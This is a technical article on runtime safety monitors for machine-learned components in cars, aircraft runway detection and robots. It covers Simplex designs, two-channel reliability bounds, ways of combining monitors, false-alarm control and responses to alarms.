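The guarantee applies only to obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. It would not cover a car that missed a stop sign, because the danger is a vehicle crossing the junction. The safety layer also has no information about lanes, so it may trigger an emergency stop for a car parked beside the road.

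### Synergistic Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid these needless stops by letting the learned layer and the safety layer pass information to each other.

Sending information from the safety layer to the learned layer is the easier case. When a planned action would violate a safety constraint, the safety layer sends back the constraint, such as the position of the obstacle, and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. However the learned layer uses this information, the car carries out only actions that pass the check or the verified safe action. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available.

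The opposite direction is normally forbidden. Bansal and colleagues cite ISO 26262 and DO-178C as prohibiting a safety layer from using learned information that nobody can verify, because a fault in the learned component could then disable the check. If the safety layer looked for obstacles only where the learned detector had already found some, it would miss every obstacle the detector missed.

To decide when an exception is safe, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. They look at a function's position in the graph relative to the learned obstacle detector that the safety layer guards.

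| Position | Example | May the safety layer use the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could corrupt both the detector and the check |
| Independent: no path of arrows leads from either one to the other | Lane detection | Yes |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Route planning | Excluded, because it would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

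In this design, the safety layer therefore uses the learned lane estimates. It brakes hard for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. The design guarantees that an obstacle missed by the obstacle detector causes no unsafe action as long as the lane detector is right.

The guarantee does not apply when both detectors are wrong, and here the change has a cost. Let a be the probability that a wrong lane estimate causes an unsafe action directly, b the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and c the probability that the wrong lane estimate misleads the safety layer. When both detectors fail, the probability of an unsafe action is

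- a + b − ab for the learned layer alone,
- a with Perception Simplex, and
- a + bc − abc with Synergistic Simplex.

If a is 0.1, b is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the results are 0.91, 0.10 and about 0.51. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and argue that the guarantee didn't cover lane faults anyway. That seems too generous, because if the lane estimate wrongly puts a stationary car in the next lane, the system only releases the accelerator when it should make an emergency stop, whereas the older design would have braked.

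The paper does not measure how often the two detectors fail together, which determines how much this matters. "Independent" means only that neither output feeds into the other. In the experiments, both outputs came from the same end-to-end network, TransFuser++, which processed the same camera and laser data. Glare or an unusual scene could disturb both outputs.

The experiments used the CARLA driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each of two situations.

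| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. No design, including the learned layer alone, collided with the obstacle in the next lane, because that obstacle was never in the way. The experiments also assumed correct lane estimates and working sensors, so they do not test the case in which the new design is weaker.

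TransFuser++ could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested passing constraints in that direction, from safety layer to planner, in another simulator, nuPlan. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. No experiment tested both directions together.

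### Why separately built channels fail together

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that multiplying the failure rates of two channels does not give their joint failure rate, even when the developers of the two channels never speak to each other. Some cases are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the case is more likely to be hard and the other channel is more likely to fail too. If a model misses one sign in 500 and a separate check also misses one in 500, both will therefore miss the same sign more often than one time in 250,000.

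Suppose that one stop sign in 100 is half hidden. Two separately built networks each miss 10% of the half-hidden signs and 0.1% of the others. Within each group, a miss by one network makes a miss by the other no more likely. Each network then misses about 0.2% of all signs, but the probability that both miss the same sign is

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0001.

That is one sign in 10,000, about 25 times as many as the multiplication suggests. In general,

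P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average failure probabilities, and θ₁ and θ₂ measure how difficult each case is for each kind of channel. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be difficult for both.

A different sensor can change this. Suppose that half-hidden signs are no harder than average for a second channel, but that it misses 10% of the signs in a different group, which also makes up one in 100 signs. Its average miss rate is the same, but the two channels now miss the same sign only about three times in a million. This is slightly less often than multiplying their miss rates predicts, because the covariance is negative. For example, a low sun can dazzle a camera but has much less effect on a laser scanner that supplies its own light, although fog may impair both.

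Even the two similar networks together are about 20 times better than one. Littlewood and Rushby think sceptics have been unfair to redundancy on this point. In experiments, separately written programs often failed together, but the average benefit could still be considerable. However, an average over many projects does not show how much a particular pair gains. To calculate that, engineers need the covariance as well as the two failure rates.

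### A bound for a very simple channel

Littlewood had met this problem in the early 1990s, when he was helping to assess the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Either of two systems could shut the reactor down. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby show that this difference makes the calculation much easier.

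Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A demand is a situation in which the system must act, such as an obstacle ahead. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both A and B fail on the same demand.
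2. B never fails if it has no fault. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B has a fault. (This allows for the worst case, in which a faulty B fails every time A does.)
3. B either has a fault or it does not, and this is the same for every demand. With pA and pB known, a failure of A on one demand does not change the chance that B has a fault. The probability of both is therefore pA × pB.

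The last step is valid because pB describes the channel as a whole, not its response to a particular case. It would be invalid if pB were the probability that B *fails*, because a failure of A suggests a difficult demand, on which B is also more likely to fail.

Littlewood and Rushby give an example with a pA of 0.001 and a pB of 0.01. The pair then fails on at most one demand in 100,000. To this they add a probability C for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistake in the requirements:

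C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a failure probability no lower than 0.00001 for such causes. With that value, the total is about 0.00002, or one demand in 50,000. Better channels would hardly improve the total. If pA and pB were both 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

A shared mistake can defeat an independent check, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier was in charge, but it could not send commands. A separate device also measured the fuel levels, but the flight warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and by the warning computer's criteria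 they had not. Littlewood and Rushby blame the failures of pump control and warning on the same flawed idea of what counted as a healthy computer.

They conclude that a monitor should check the properties that keep the whole system safe, such as enough fuel in each tank, because every component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger. In the runway tracker, a rule that compares the aircraft's true position with the runway edge would follow this advice more closely than a limit on the network's output.

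A second channel also adds false alarms, since either channel can act when there is no need. A false alarm shuts down a reactor unnecessarily, or may make a car brake hard in front of another vehicle. The bound covers only missed demands, so engineers have to assess the risk of false alarms separately.

### Why a learned monitor cannot use the bound

The bound is valid only if B may be free of faults. Developers can support that claim with a formal proof, thorough analysis and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for suitable software, but admit that nobody has much experience in estimating them. One failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the channel.

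Engineers have usually already seen a learned monitor fail. Dario and colleagues' box monitor, for example, missed about four out of five of the runway detector's errors. Because of these misses, the probability that it contains a fault, pB, is 1, and the bound is pA × 1, the same as with no monitor. Such a monitor may still be useful, but engineers have to show this by measuring how many of the model's failures it catches. They cannot use the monitor's general miss rate as pB, because that rate measures how often the monitor fails, not whether it has a fault.

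Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement a little. They call B "quasi-perfect" if it fails on no more than a very small share ε of demands. With pB now the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect but still fails. The second covers the case where B is not quasi-perfect, and again assumes that B fails whenever A does. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

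In one of their examples, ε is one in ten million. An assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that pB is below 0.01. The two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the pair fails on fewer than about two demands in ten million.

The extension makes successful tests more useful. A long run without failures may mean that B is perfect or only that its faults are extremely rare. Under cautious assumptions, even endless success may not raise confidence that B is perfect, but it can raise confidence that B is quasi-perfect. The improvement is slow. In another example, 100,000 tests without a failure lowered the bound for the pair from about 11 to 3.5 failures per million demands, at 85% confidence.

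The new bound does not justify the learned monitor either. The bound is lower than pA only if ε is lower than pA, so B has to fail less often than A. A monitor that misses one failure in ten fails too often, but a check with explicit rules, such as comparing GPS positions with a boundary, might qualify if its sensor is reliable enough.

### Further training can weaken the monitor

A monitor can use a different sensor and no machine learning and still depend on the model in one respect, because the model determines which dangerous situations arise. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this could undermine a common safety argument. In that argument, engineers measure how often the driving network causes a hazard and what share of hazards the monitor stops, then calculate the accident rate from both. If the network improves,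 they assume the monitor still stops the same share.

Terrosi and colleagues trained a network to drive in CARLA and saved it at five stages of training. A conventional program monitored the car with a laser scanner. It compared two successive measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object, and braked if the distance became too short. The researchers tested every version of the network in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

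They first let each version drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Both tests therefore contained the same hazards. The monitor could help prevent accidents, and its false alarms could not cause any.

The table compares the second and fifth stages of training. The detection rate here is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

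| Traffic | Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor | Detection rate | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
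| Twice both | 2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice both | 5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Further training made the network safer on its own at every level of traffic, but the complete vehicle crashed more often. With twice the traffic, the network alone caused 26% fewer crashes per kilometre, while the vehicle with the monitor had 18% more. An engineer who assumed an unchanged detection rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels, 39% below the measured average of 0.174.

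For example, suppose a network drives towards 80 parked cars and steers into the path of 20 cars coming from the side. The monitor detects every parked car in time but none of the others, so the vehicle crashes 20 times. Training then removes 75 of the hazards with parked cars but adds five from the side. Hazards fall from 100 to 30 and the detection rate falls from 80% to 17%, but crashes rise to 25. If training had only removed hazards, the detection rate could still have fallen, but the vehicle could not have become less safe.

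The result was not uniform. The vehicle was safer at the fifth stage than at the first at every level of traffic, and the smallest difference in the table, in normal traffic, could be due to chance. All five versions came from a single training run and crashed every few kilometres, even with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. That proof is enough to rule out assuming a fixed detection rate in a safety argument.

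Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply since 2022, so we don't know how common the effect is in cars that drive well. The likely cause could affect those cars too, though. For example, if developers retrained the stop-sign model on foggy images, it might miss fewer signs in fog. A larger share of its remaining misses would then occur in clear weather, where a fog monitor gives no warning. Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which takes far more work than testing each once.

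## Combine the monitors and measure what they still miss

A car could check the stop-sign component with GPS rules, an uncertainty wrapper, an image-property check and a map. All four may raise alarms on the same image, so engineers have to choose a rule that turns the alarms into one decision on whether to accept the model's answer. They then have to test the combination, because the monitors' separate detection rates do not show how many missed signs get past all of them.

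### Four combination rules

The any-alarm rule rejects an output if at least one monitor raises an alarm. It catches every error that any monitor catches, but it also includes every monitor's false alarms. The all-alarm rule rejects an output only if every monitor raises an alarm. This removes most false alarms, but an error gets through if even one monitor misses it. Voting rules, such as two alarms out of three, lie in between.

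When monitors run in a fixed sequence and each can reject the output on its own, the decisions are the same as under the any-alarm rule, and the order affects only delay and the amount of computation. Other sequences use a lightweight monitor to decide when to run one that needs more computation. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) simulated this for software agents built on language models. A lightweight monitor passed suspicious steps to a second language model, which acted as a judge. If the judge caught 90% of failures, as the design assumed, the sequence caught 82% as many failures as judging every step would have. A real judge caught only 55%, which lowered the figure to 43%.

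A learned weighting combines the monitors' scores before anything raises an alarm. A common choice is logistic regression, which for two scores s₁ and s₂ gives

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))).

Training on labelled errors sets the constant b and the weights w₁ and w₂. Two moderately high scores can trigger an alarm together, but a low score from one monitor can cancel a high score from the other.

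Under any of these rules, the result depends on how much the monitors' misses overlap. Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of the model's errors. With the any-alarm rule, the pair could miss none if the two sets of misses don't overlap, or 30% if both monitors miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The true figure is often higher because both monitors tend to miss errors on hard images. Engineers can find it only by running both monitors on the same images.

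### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues measure a combination with three shares. For n labelled images, let f(x) be the model's answer to image x, y the true answer, and m(x) the decision of the monitors, which is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". Then

- safety gain = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n,
- residual hazard = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n,
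- availability cost = (number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, and the detection rate is the safety gain divided by that error rate. If every test image contains a stop sign, the residual hazard is the rate at which signs are missed without a warning, so engineers can compare it directly with the target of 0.002. Those images give the availability cost only for junctions with a stop sign, so engineers need images without stop signs to find out how often the car would slow down elsewhere.

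A monitor that rejects every image has a residual hazard of zero. It therefore helps to calculate a fourth number as well, the error rate among the accepted images:

residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost).

If the monitors rejected images at random, this rate would stay the same as without monitors.

All these measures count every error equally. For a runway detector, a box that is slightly too small counts as much as a missed runway. Engineers who know which errors are more dangerous can give those errors more weight.

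### Three monitors on one runway detector

In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues tested three different kinds of monitor singly, in pairs and together on the same images, which researchers rarely do. The three monitors were the ODD rules for position and attitude, the ranges for four image properties, and the box monitor. The ODD rules and the image-property check run before the detector, the box monitor runs after it, and any of the three can reject the image.

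The 2,212 test images show 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The detector is wrong on an image if it misses the runway or if the area shared by its box and the true box is less than 70% of the area they cover together. By this fairly strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
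|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD rules and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD rules and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image properties and box monitor | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

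Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors and cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also rejected 39% of the detector's correct answers, or 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such a system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

They also describe the combined safety gains as nearly matching the sum of the separate ones, and take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. The separate gains add up to 12.7%, however, and the three monitors together achieved 9.7%. A better comparison is with independent misses, which would leave

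20.2% × (15.6/20.2) × (16.1/20.2) × (16.2/20.2) ≈ 10.0%.

The measured 10.5% amounts to only about 11 more images. Images of the same runway resemble each other, so with 79 runways a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Near-independence doesn't show that the monitors are good at finding errors, because a monitor that raised alarms at random would also be independent of the others. Two of these monitors come close to raising alarms at random. The ODD rules rejected 23% of the detector's errors and 20% of its correct answers, and the image-property check rejected 20% and 19%. Rejecting as many images at random as the three monitors did together would have left a residual hazard of about 12.0%, so their ability to find errors accounts for only 1.5 of the 9.7 percentage points by which they reduced the hazard.

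In the same comparison, adding the image-property check to the other two monitors rejected a further 13.1% of the images. The detector was wrong on 17.6% of these, the same as its error rate on all the images that the other two monitors had accepted. On this test set, then, the image-property check was no better at catching the detector's errors than rejecting images at random.

The ODD rules and the image check can still be useful for flagging images that the test evidence does not cover. About a fifth of the test images broke the ODD rules, but an aircraft on a normal approach would probably trigger fewer of these alarms. The image check is also more useful when the image is damaged.

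### Fog, noise and blur

To test this, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage, each at three strengths, to all the test images. The ODD monitor cannot detect such damage, so the table shows some of the 15 results for the other two monitors combined.

| Damage | Detector errors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 46.6% |
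| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 0.9% | 67.2% | 95.6% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 32.6% |

The image-property check accounted for nearly all of the reduction in residual hazard. Adding the box monitor lowered it by at most a further 5.2 percentage points in any of the 15 conditions. The residual hazard was zero in six conditions, but in each of them the monitors rejected all or almost all of the images, which in effect shut the detector down. That may be the right response to a camera fault. It is harder to justify in heavy fog on the detector's results alone, because the detector was still right on 70.7% of the images and the monitors rejected 95% of those. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because such conditions are fairly rare.

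The result for medium frosted blur is the most worrying. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image-property check rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as of undamaged images. With both monitors, the error rate among accepted images was about 41%, slightly higher than the 38.6% without any monitor, because the monitors rejected a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. An average over all 15 conditions would have hidden this failure.

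### Two branches that miss the same failures

Monitors for robots show a larger overlap. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) monitors learned programs that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Its monitor has two branches, a detector and a predictor. The detector estimates from the current image whether the task is failing. The predictor uses the robot's next movement to forecast how the detector's internal description of the scene will change, and estimates the risk of failure in that future state. The monitor raises an alarm if either branch does.

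They report how the alarms overlapped in 150 simulated runs for each of two control programs, OpenVLA and π0. They had set each branch's threshold separately, using successful runs not used in training.

| Branches that raised an alarm | OpenVLA, failed runs | OpenVLA, successful runs | π0, failed runs | π0, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
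| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

On OpenVLA, the detector missed 30 of the 75 failures, the predictor missed 17, and both missed 13. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 7 (30 × 17 / 75). On π0, the detector missed 13 of the 60 failures, the predictor missed 18, and both missed 9, compared with about 4 if their misses were independent (13 × 18 / 60). Liu and colleagues do not report these expected overlaps, but they can be calculated from their counts. For each model, independent misses would produce an overlap this large in only about one in a thousand tests.

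The design makes this overlap likely because both branches use the same images and the same internal description of them. If that description lacks a feature that matters for a failure, neither branch can use it. The predictor also uses the detector's final layer to turn its forecast into a risk. The runway monitors, by contrast, used flight data, image statistics and the detector's internal values.

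False alarms overlap too, so the any-alarm rule produces fewer of them than it would if the detector and predictor were independent, and the all-alarm rule produces more. On OpenVLA, the detector raised 14 false alarms and the predictor 13. The any-alarm rule produced 21, compared with about 25 expected under independence, and the all-alarm rule produced 6, compared with between 2 and 3. On π0, the any-alarm rule produced 3 false alarms in 90 successful runs and the all-alarm rule produced 1.

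The all-alarm rule would therefore have raised 15 fewer false alarms than the any-alarm rule on OpenVLA but missed 21 more failures. On π0 it would have raised 2 fewer false alarms and missed 13 more failures. The all-alarm rule is also slower, since it must wait for the second branch. Liu and colleagues measured the average time of the first alarm as a share of the run, counting each missed failure as a full run. On OpenVLA, over several thresholds and three training repetitions, the average was 0.33 for the any-alarm rule and 0.53 for the all-alarm rule.

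However, in one of four settings, the any-alarm rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.785, lower than the all-alarm rule (0.802) and the detector alone (0.795). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm.

An engineer should also check what the second branch adds to the better one. On OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 58 failures with 13 false alarms. Adding the detector caught four more failures but caused eight more false alarms. Lowering the predictor's threshold might have had the same effect, so a fair test would compare the pair with a single monitor that gives the same number of false alarms.

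### When a second monitor pays

The answer depends mostly on which failures occur. For example, Sentinel, an older robot monitor, combines two very different detectors (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*). One compares the robot's successive plans and raises an alarm if they keep changing. The other shows a video of the robot to a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) and asks whether the robot is making progress on its task. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the first detector handles erratic movements, which need a quick reaction, and the second handles robots that move steadily but do the wrong thing.

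Overall, Sentinel caught 18% more failures than either detector alone. The gain was largest in tests where most robots failed calmly. In those tests, the plan comparison alone caught 44% of failures and the combination caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In tests with erratic failures, the plan comparison alone caught 99% and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Adding the video check increased detection to 100% but also increased false alarms to 13%, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. When a real robot pushed a chair, the detectors caught 8 and 9 of 10 failures separately and all 10 together, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

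Rates like these are specific to one model and one task. When Liu and colleagues tested the plan comparison on π0, it caught about 56 of 60 failures on average. The balanced accuracy they report implies that it also raised an alarm in almost four out of five successful runs, compared with 6% in the earlier experiment.

### Learned weighting

A learned weighting might adapt to such differences. Dubey tested one on agents that carry out tasks in many steps, using two detectors that need no examples of failure. The first predicts each step from the earlier ones and adds up the prediction errors. The second measures how far the current step is from normal, without using earlier steps. In 1,002 runs with deliberately inserted faults, the first detector caught 645 failures and the second caught 429. Both detectors missed the same 300 failures, compared with about 204 expected if their misses were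 independent.

Logistic regression then combined the two scores. It caught all of the failures that both detectors had caught, 66% of those that only the detector with memory had caught, 79% of those that only the other had caught, and 1% of the 300 that both had missed. In total, it caught about 600 failures, fewer than the better detector caught alone. No weighting of the scores would catch many of the failures that both detectors missed, because neither score contains a useful signal for them.

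Dubey also compared the methods on eight data sets by how well their scores separated failed runs from healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The weighting had the best average, 0.826, against 0.807 and 0.802 for the single detectors. But on seven of the eight data sets it was no better than the best single detector for that data set. Its detection rate was no better than the best single detector's on any data set and was 14 percentage points lower on average. Each single detector did badly on at least one data set but the weighting did not, so it is a sensible default when engineers do not know which conditions to expect. If they can test on data from the actual application, they may get better results by choosing the single detector that does best on it.

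The best weight for the detector without memory also varied, from 0.38 where faults had many steps to develop to 0.99 where they had few. Weights learned in one application may therefore be wrong in another.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) uses two independent scores to illustrate another weakness of adding scores together. For ordinary inputs, each score follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a fault raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The sum has the same distribution as for ordinary inputs, so a monitor that allows 5% false alarms on the sum catches only 5% of these faults. Checking each score separately, with the same overall limit on false alarms, would catch about 17%. If the fault raised both scores by 1, the sum would catch about 41% and separate checks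 about 32%. Separate checks are safer when nobody knows how a future fault will affect the scores.

### Limit the total number of false alarms

Under the any-alarm rule, false alarms add up. If each of five monitors rejects 1% of correct answers, the combination rejects at most 5%, and 4.9% if the false alarms are independent. The runway monitors separately rejected 19.9%, 18.8% and 8.3% of the detector's correct answers. Together they rejected 39%, close to the 40% expected if their false alarms were independent.

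Engineers can instead set a false-alarm limit for the whole combination and derive each monitor's threshold from it. Conformal p-values, which Novello and colleagues calculate for a single detector, put all the monitors on one scale, where a lower value means a more unusual image. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of monitors. With three monitors and a limit of 5%, each raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.0167. The limit then holds however the monitors depend on each other.

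Magesh and colleagues use a rule that also gives credit for agreement. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

α × i / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Here α is the limit on false alarms. The sum in C makes the limit valid for any dependence between the monitors, which matters because all of them examine the same image. The term ε is a margin for an unlucky calibration set, and a smaller ε requires more calibration images. For three monitors, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, C is about 3.67. The combination then raises an alarm if

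- the smallest p-value is at most 0.0045,
- the two smallest are both at most 0.0091, or
- all three are at most 0.0136.

With the same margin for calibration, Bonferroni's method would require a single p-value of at most 0.0083. It is therefore more sensitive to a fault that affects only one monitor, such as a position outside Germany, and less sensitive to a fault that slightly affects all three.

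The margin for an unlucky calibration set is worth having. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how far the true false-alarm rate can stray from the intended one. With 100 calibration images and an intended rate of 10%, the true rate will exceed 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 images, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. Lower intended rates need more data. At an intended rate of 1%, the true rate still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%, even with 1,600 images.

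Magesh and colleagues combined up to 11 scores from inside an image classifier and allowed 10% false alarms. For one classifier, the combination detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of the images from each of four unfamiliar collections, while three methods used alone detected between 73% and 96%. This consistency is valuable when nobody knows what inputs the system will receive. But adding scores can lower detection, because each one tightens the thresholds for the rest. For another classifier, adding one group of scores lowered the detection rate on one collection from 95.2% to 92.8%.

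These corrections limit false alarms but don't guarantee any level of detection. The usual limit covers all ordinary images, including those the model gets wrong. To limit the share of correct answers lost to false alarms, engineers can calibrate only on images that the model answers correctly. This limit holds as long as conditions stay as they were when the engineers collected the images.

### Why Fisher's method can fail

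Fisher's method looks like an attractive alternative because it turns several weak warnings into a strong one. It calculates

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

and compares the result with a standard limit, which is 9.49 for two p-values and 5% false alarms. If two monitors both give a p-value of 0.04, the result is about 12.9, and the combined p-value is 0.012.

The limit is correct only if the p-values are independent. If the second monitor merely repeats the first, its p-value of 0.04 adds no evidence, but the method still counts it. The method would then raise an alarm whenever the shared p-value was at most 0.093, so the false-alarm rate would be 9.3% instead of 5%. Real monitors are partly dependent, and engineers seldom know how strongly.

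Bates and colleagues found a less obvious failure when a single monitor combines evidence over many images. Even if the images are independent, their p-values are not, because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If the calibration images happen to be more typical than average, new images will all look slightly more unusual than they are. With three times as many new images as calibration images, an intended false-alarm rate of 5% rises to 20.5% on average, and to at least 71.7% for the worst tenth of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues give a corrected limit for this case, but it does not help when several monitors check one image. Bonferroni's method or the rule used by Magesh and colleagues is safer there.

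### A procedure for the stop-sign component

1. **List the threats.** Engineers write down what could make the model miss a sign, such as fog, a dirty lens, a branch in front of the sign, a foreign road, a redesigned sign, or an ordinary image that the model simply gets wrong. They estimate from fleet records how often each occurs. Sentinel's results show why this comes first: the same second detector was very useful for one kind of failure and mostly a source of false alarms for another.

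2. **Pick a monitor for each threat.** It should use evidence that the threat does not disturb in the same way as it disturbs the model. A GPS check covers foreign roads, an image-property check covers a dirty lens, and a map covers many hidden signs. If two monitors use the same internal description of the image, engineers should expect them to miss many of the same signs. A threat without a monitor stays on the list, and its share of the misses counts fully towards the residual hazard.

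3. **Record the alarms of every monitor on one labelled set.** For each image, the record shows whether the model was right and which monitors raised an alarm, as in the table for OpenVLA and π0. All monitors have to run on every image, even if an earlier one in the sequence would normally have rejected it. Otherwise the later ones appear to catch less than they do. In the runway experiment, for example, the box monitor caught 4.0% on its own but added only 2.3% after the other two. The number of model errors matters more here than the number of images. A model that misses one sign in 500 gives only 200 misses in 100,000 images, so engineers may need extra images of difficult conditions, which they then weight by how often those conditions occur.

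4. **Choose the thresholds together.** Engineers set a limit on the availability cost and look for the thresholds that leave the lowest residual hazard within it. They also check what each monitor contributes alone. Suppose that the model misses 400 of 100,000 signs and 70 of these get past three monitors. The image check is the only one to catch 10 of the misses, but it is also the only one to reject 1,500 correct answers. Removing it would raise the residual hazard from 0.07% to 0.08% and lower the availability cost by 1.5 percentage points. Engineers should look at each condition separately before they decide, because a check that adds little on average may be the only one that reacts to a dirty lens.

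5. **Test the finished combination on fresh data.** Engineers who try many monitors and thresholds will find some that fit the labelled set by luck. They therefore fix everything and run the model and all monitors once on new images, from places and days that played no part in the earlier steps. Dubey gives an idea of the difference this makes. After inspecting failed runs, he wrote simple checks that recalculate an agent's stated total from the data it had received. They caught 60% of the failures in the runs he had inspected and 54% in 120 later ones, with no false alarms in either. As Terrosi and colleagues recommend, any change to the model calls for another test of the whole combination.

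## Decide what the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system reacts correctly and in time. Suppose again that the model misses 400 of 100,000 stop signs and that 70 of these misses get past the monitors, a residual hazard of 0.07%. If the reaction fails after one in ten of the 330 justified alarms, the car also passes 33 signs despite a warning, and the total rises to about 0.10%. In general, the share of signs that the car handles wrongly is

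residual hazard + safety gain × r,

where r is the share of justified alarms after which the reaction fails. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors end with a simple flag and do not investigate what the system should do next.

### Four ways to handle an uncertain value

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four designs for this step. Its example is platooning, in which vehicles follow each other closely under automatic control. The gap must be long enough for the follower to stop even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. How hard the leader can brake depends on the grip between its tyres and the road, expressed as a friction coefficient μ (about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.14 on ice). A learned component estimates μ, and an estimate that is too low is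 dangerous because the leader could then stop in a shorter distance than the follower's controller expects.

If both vehicles travel at speed v and only grip limits the leader's braking, the safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2gμ,

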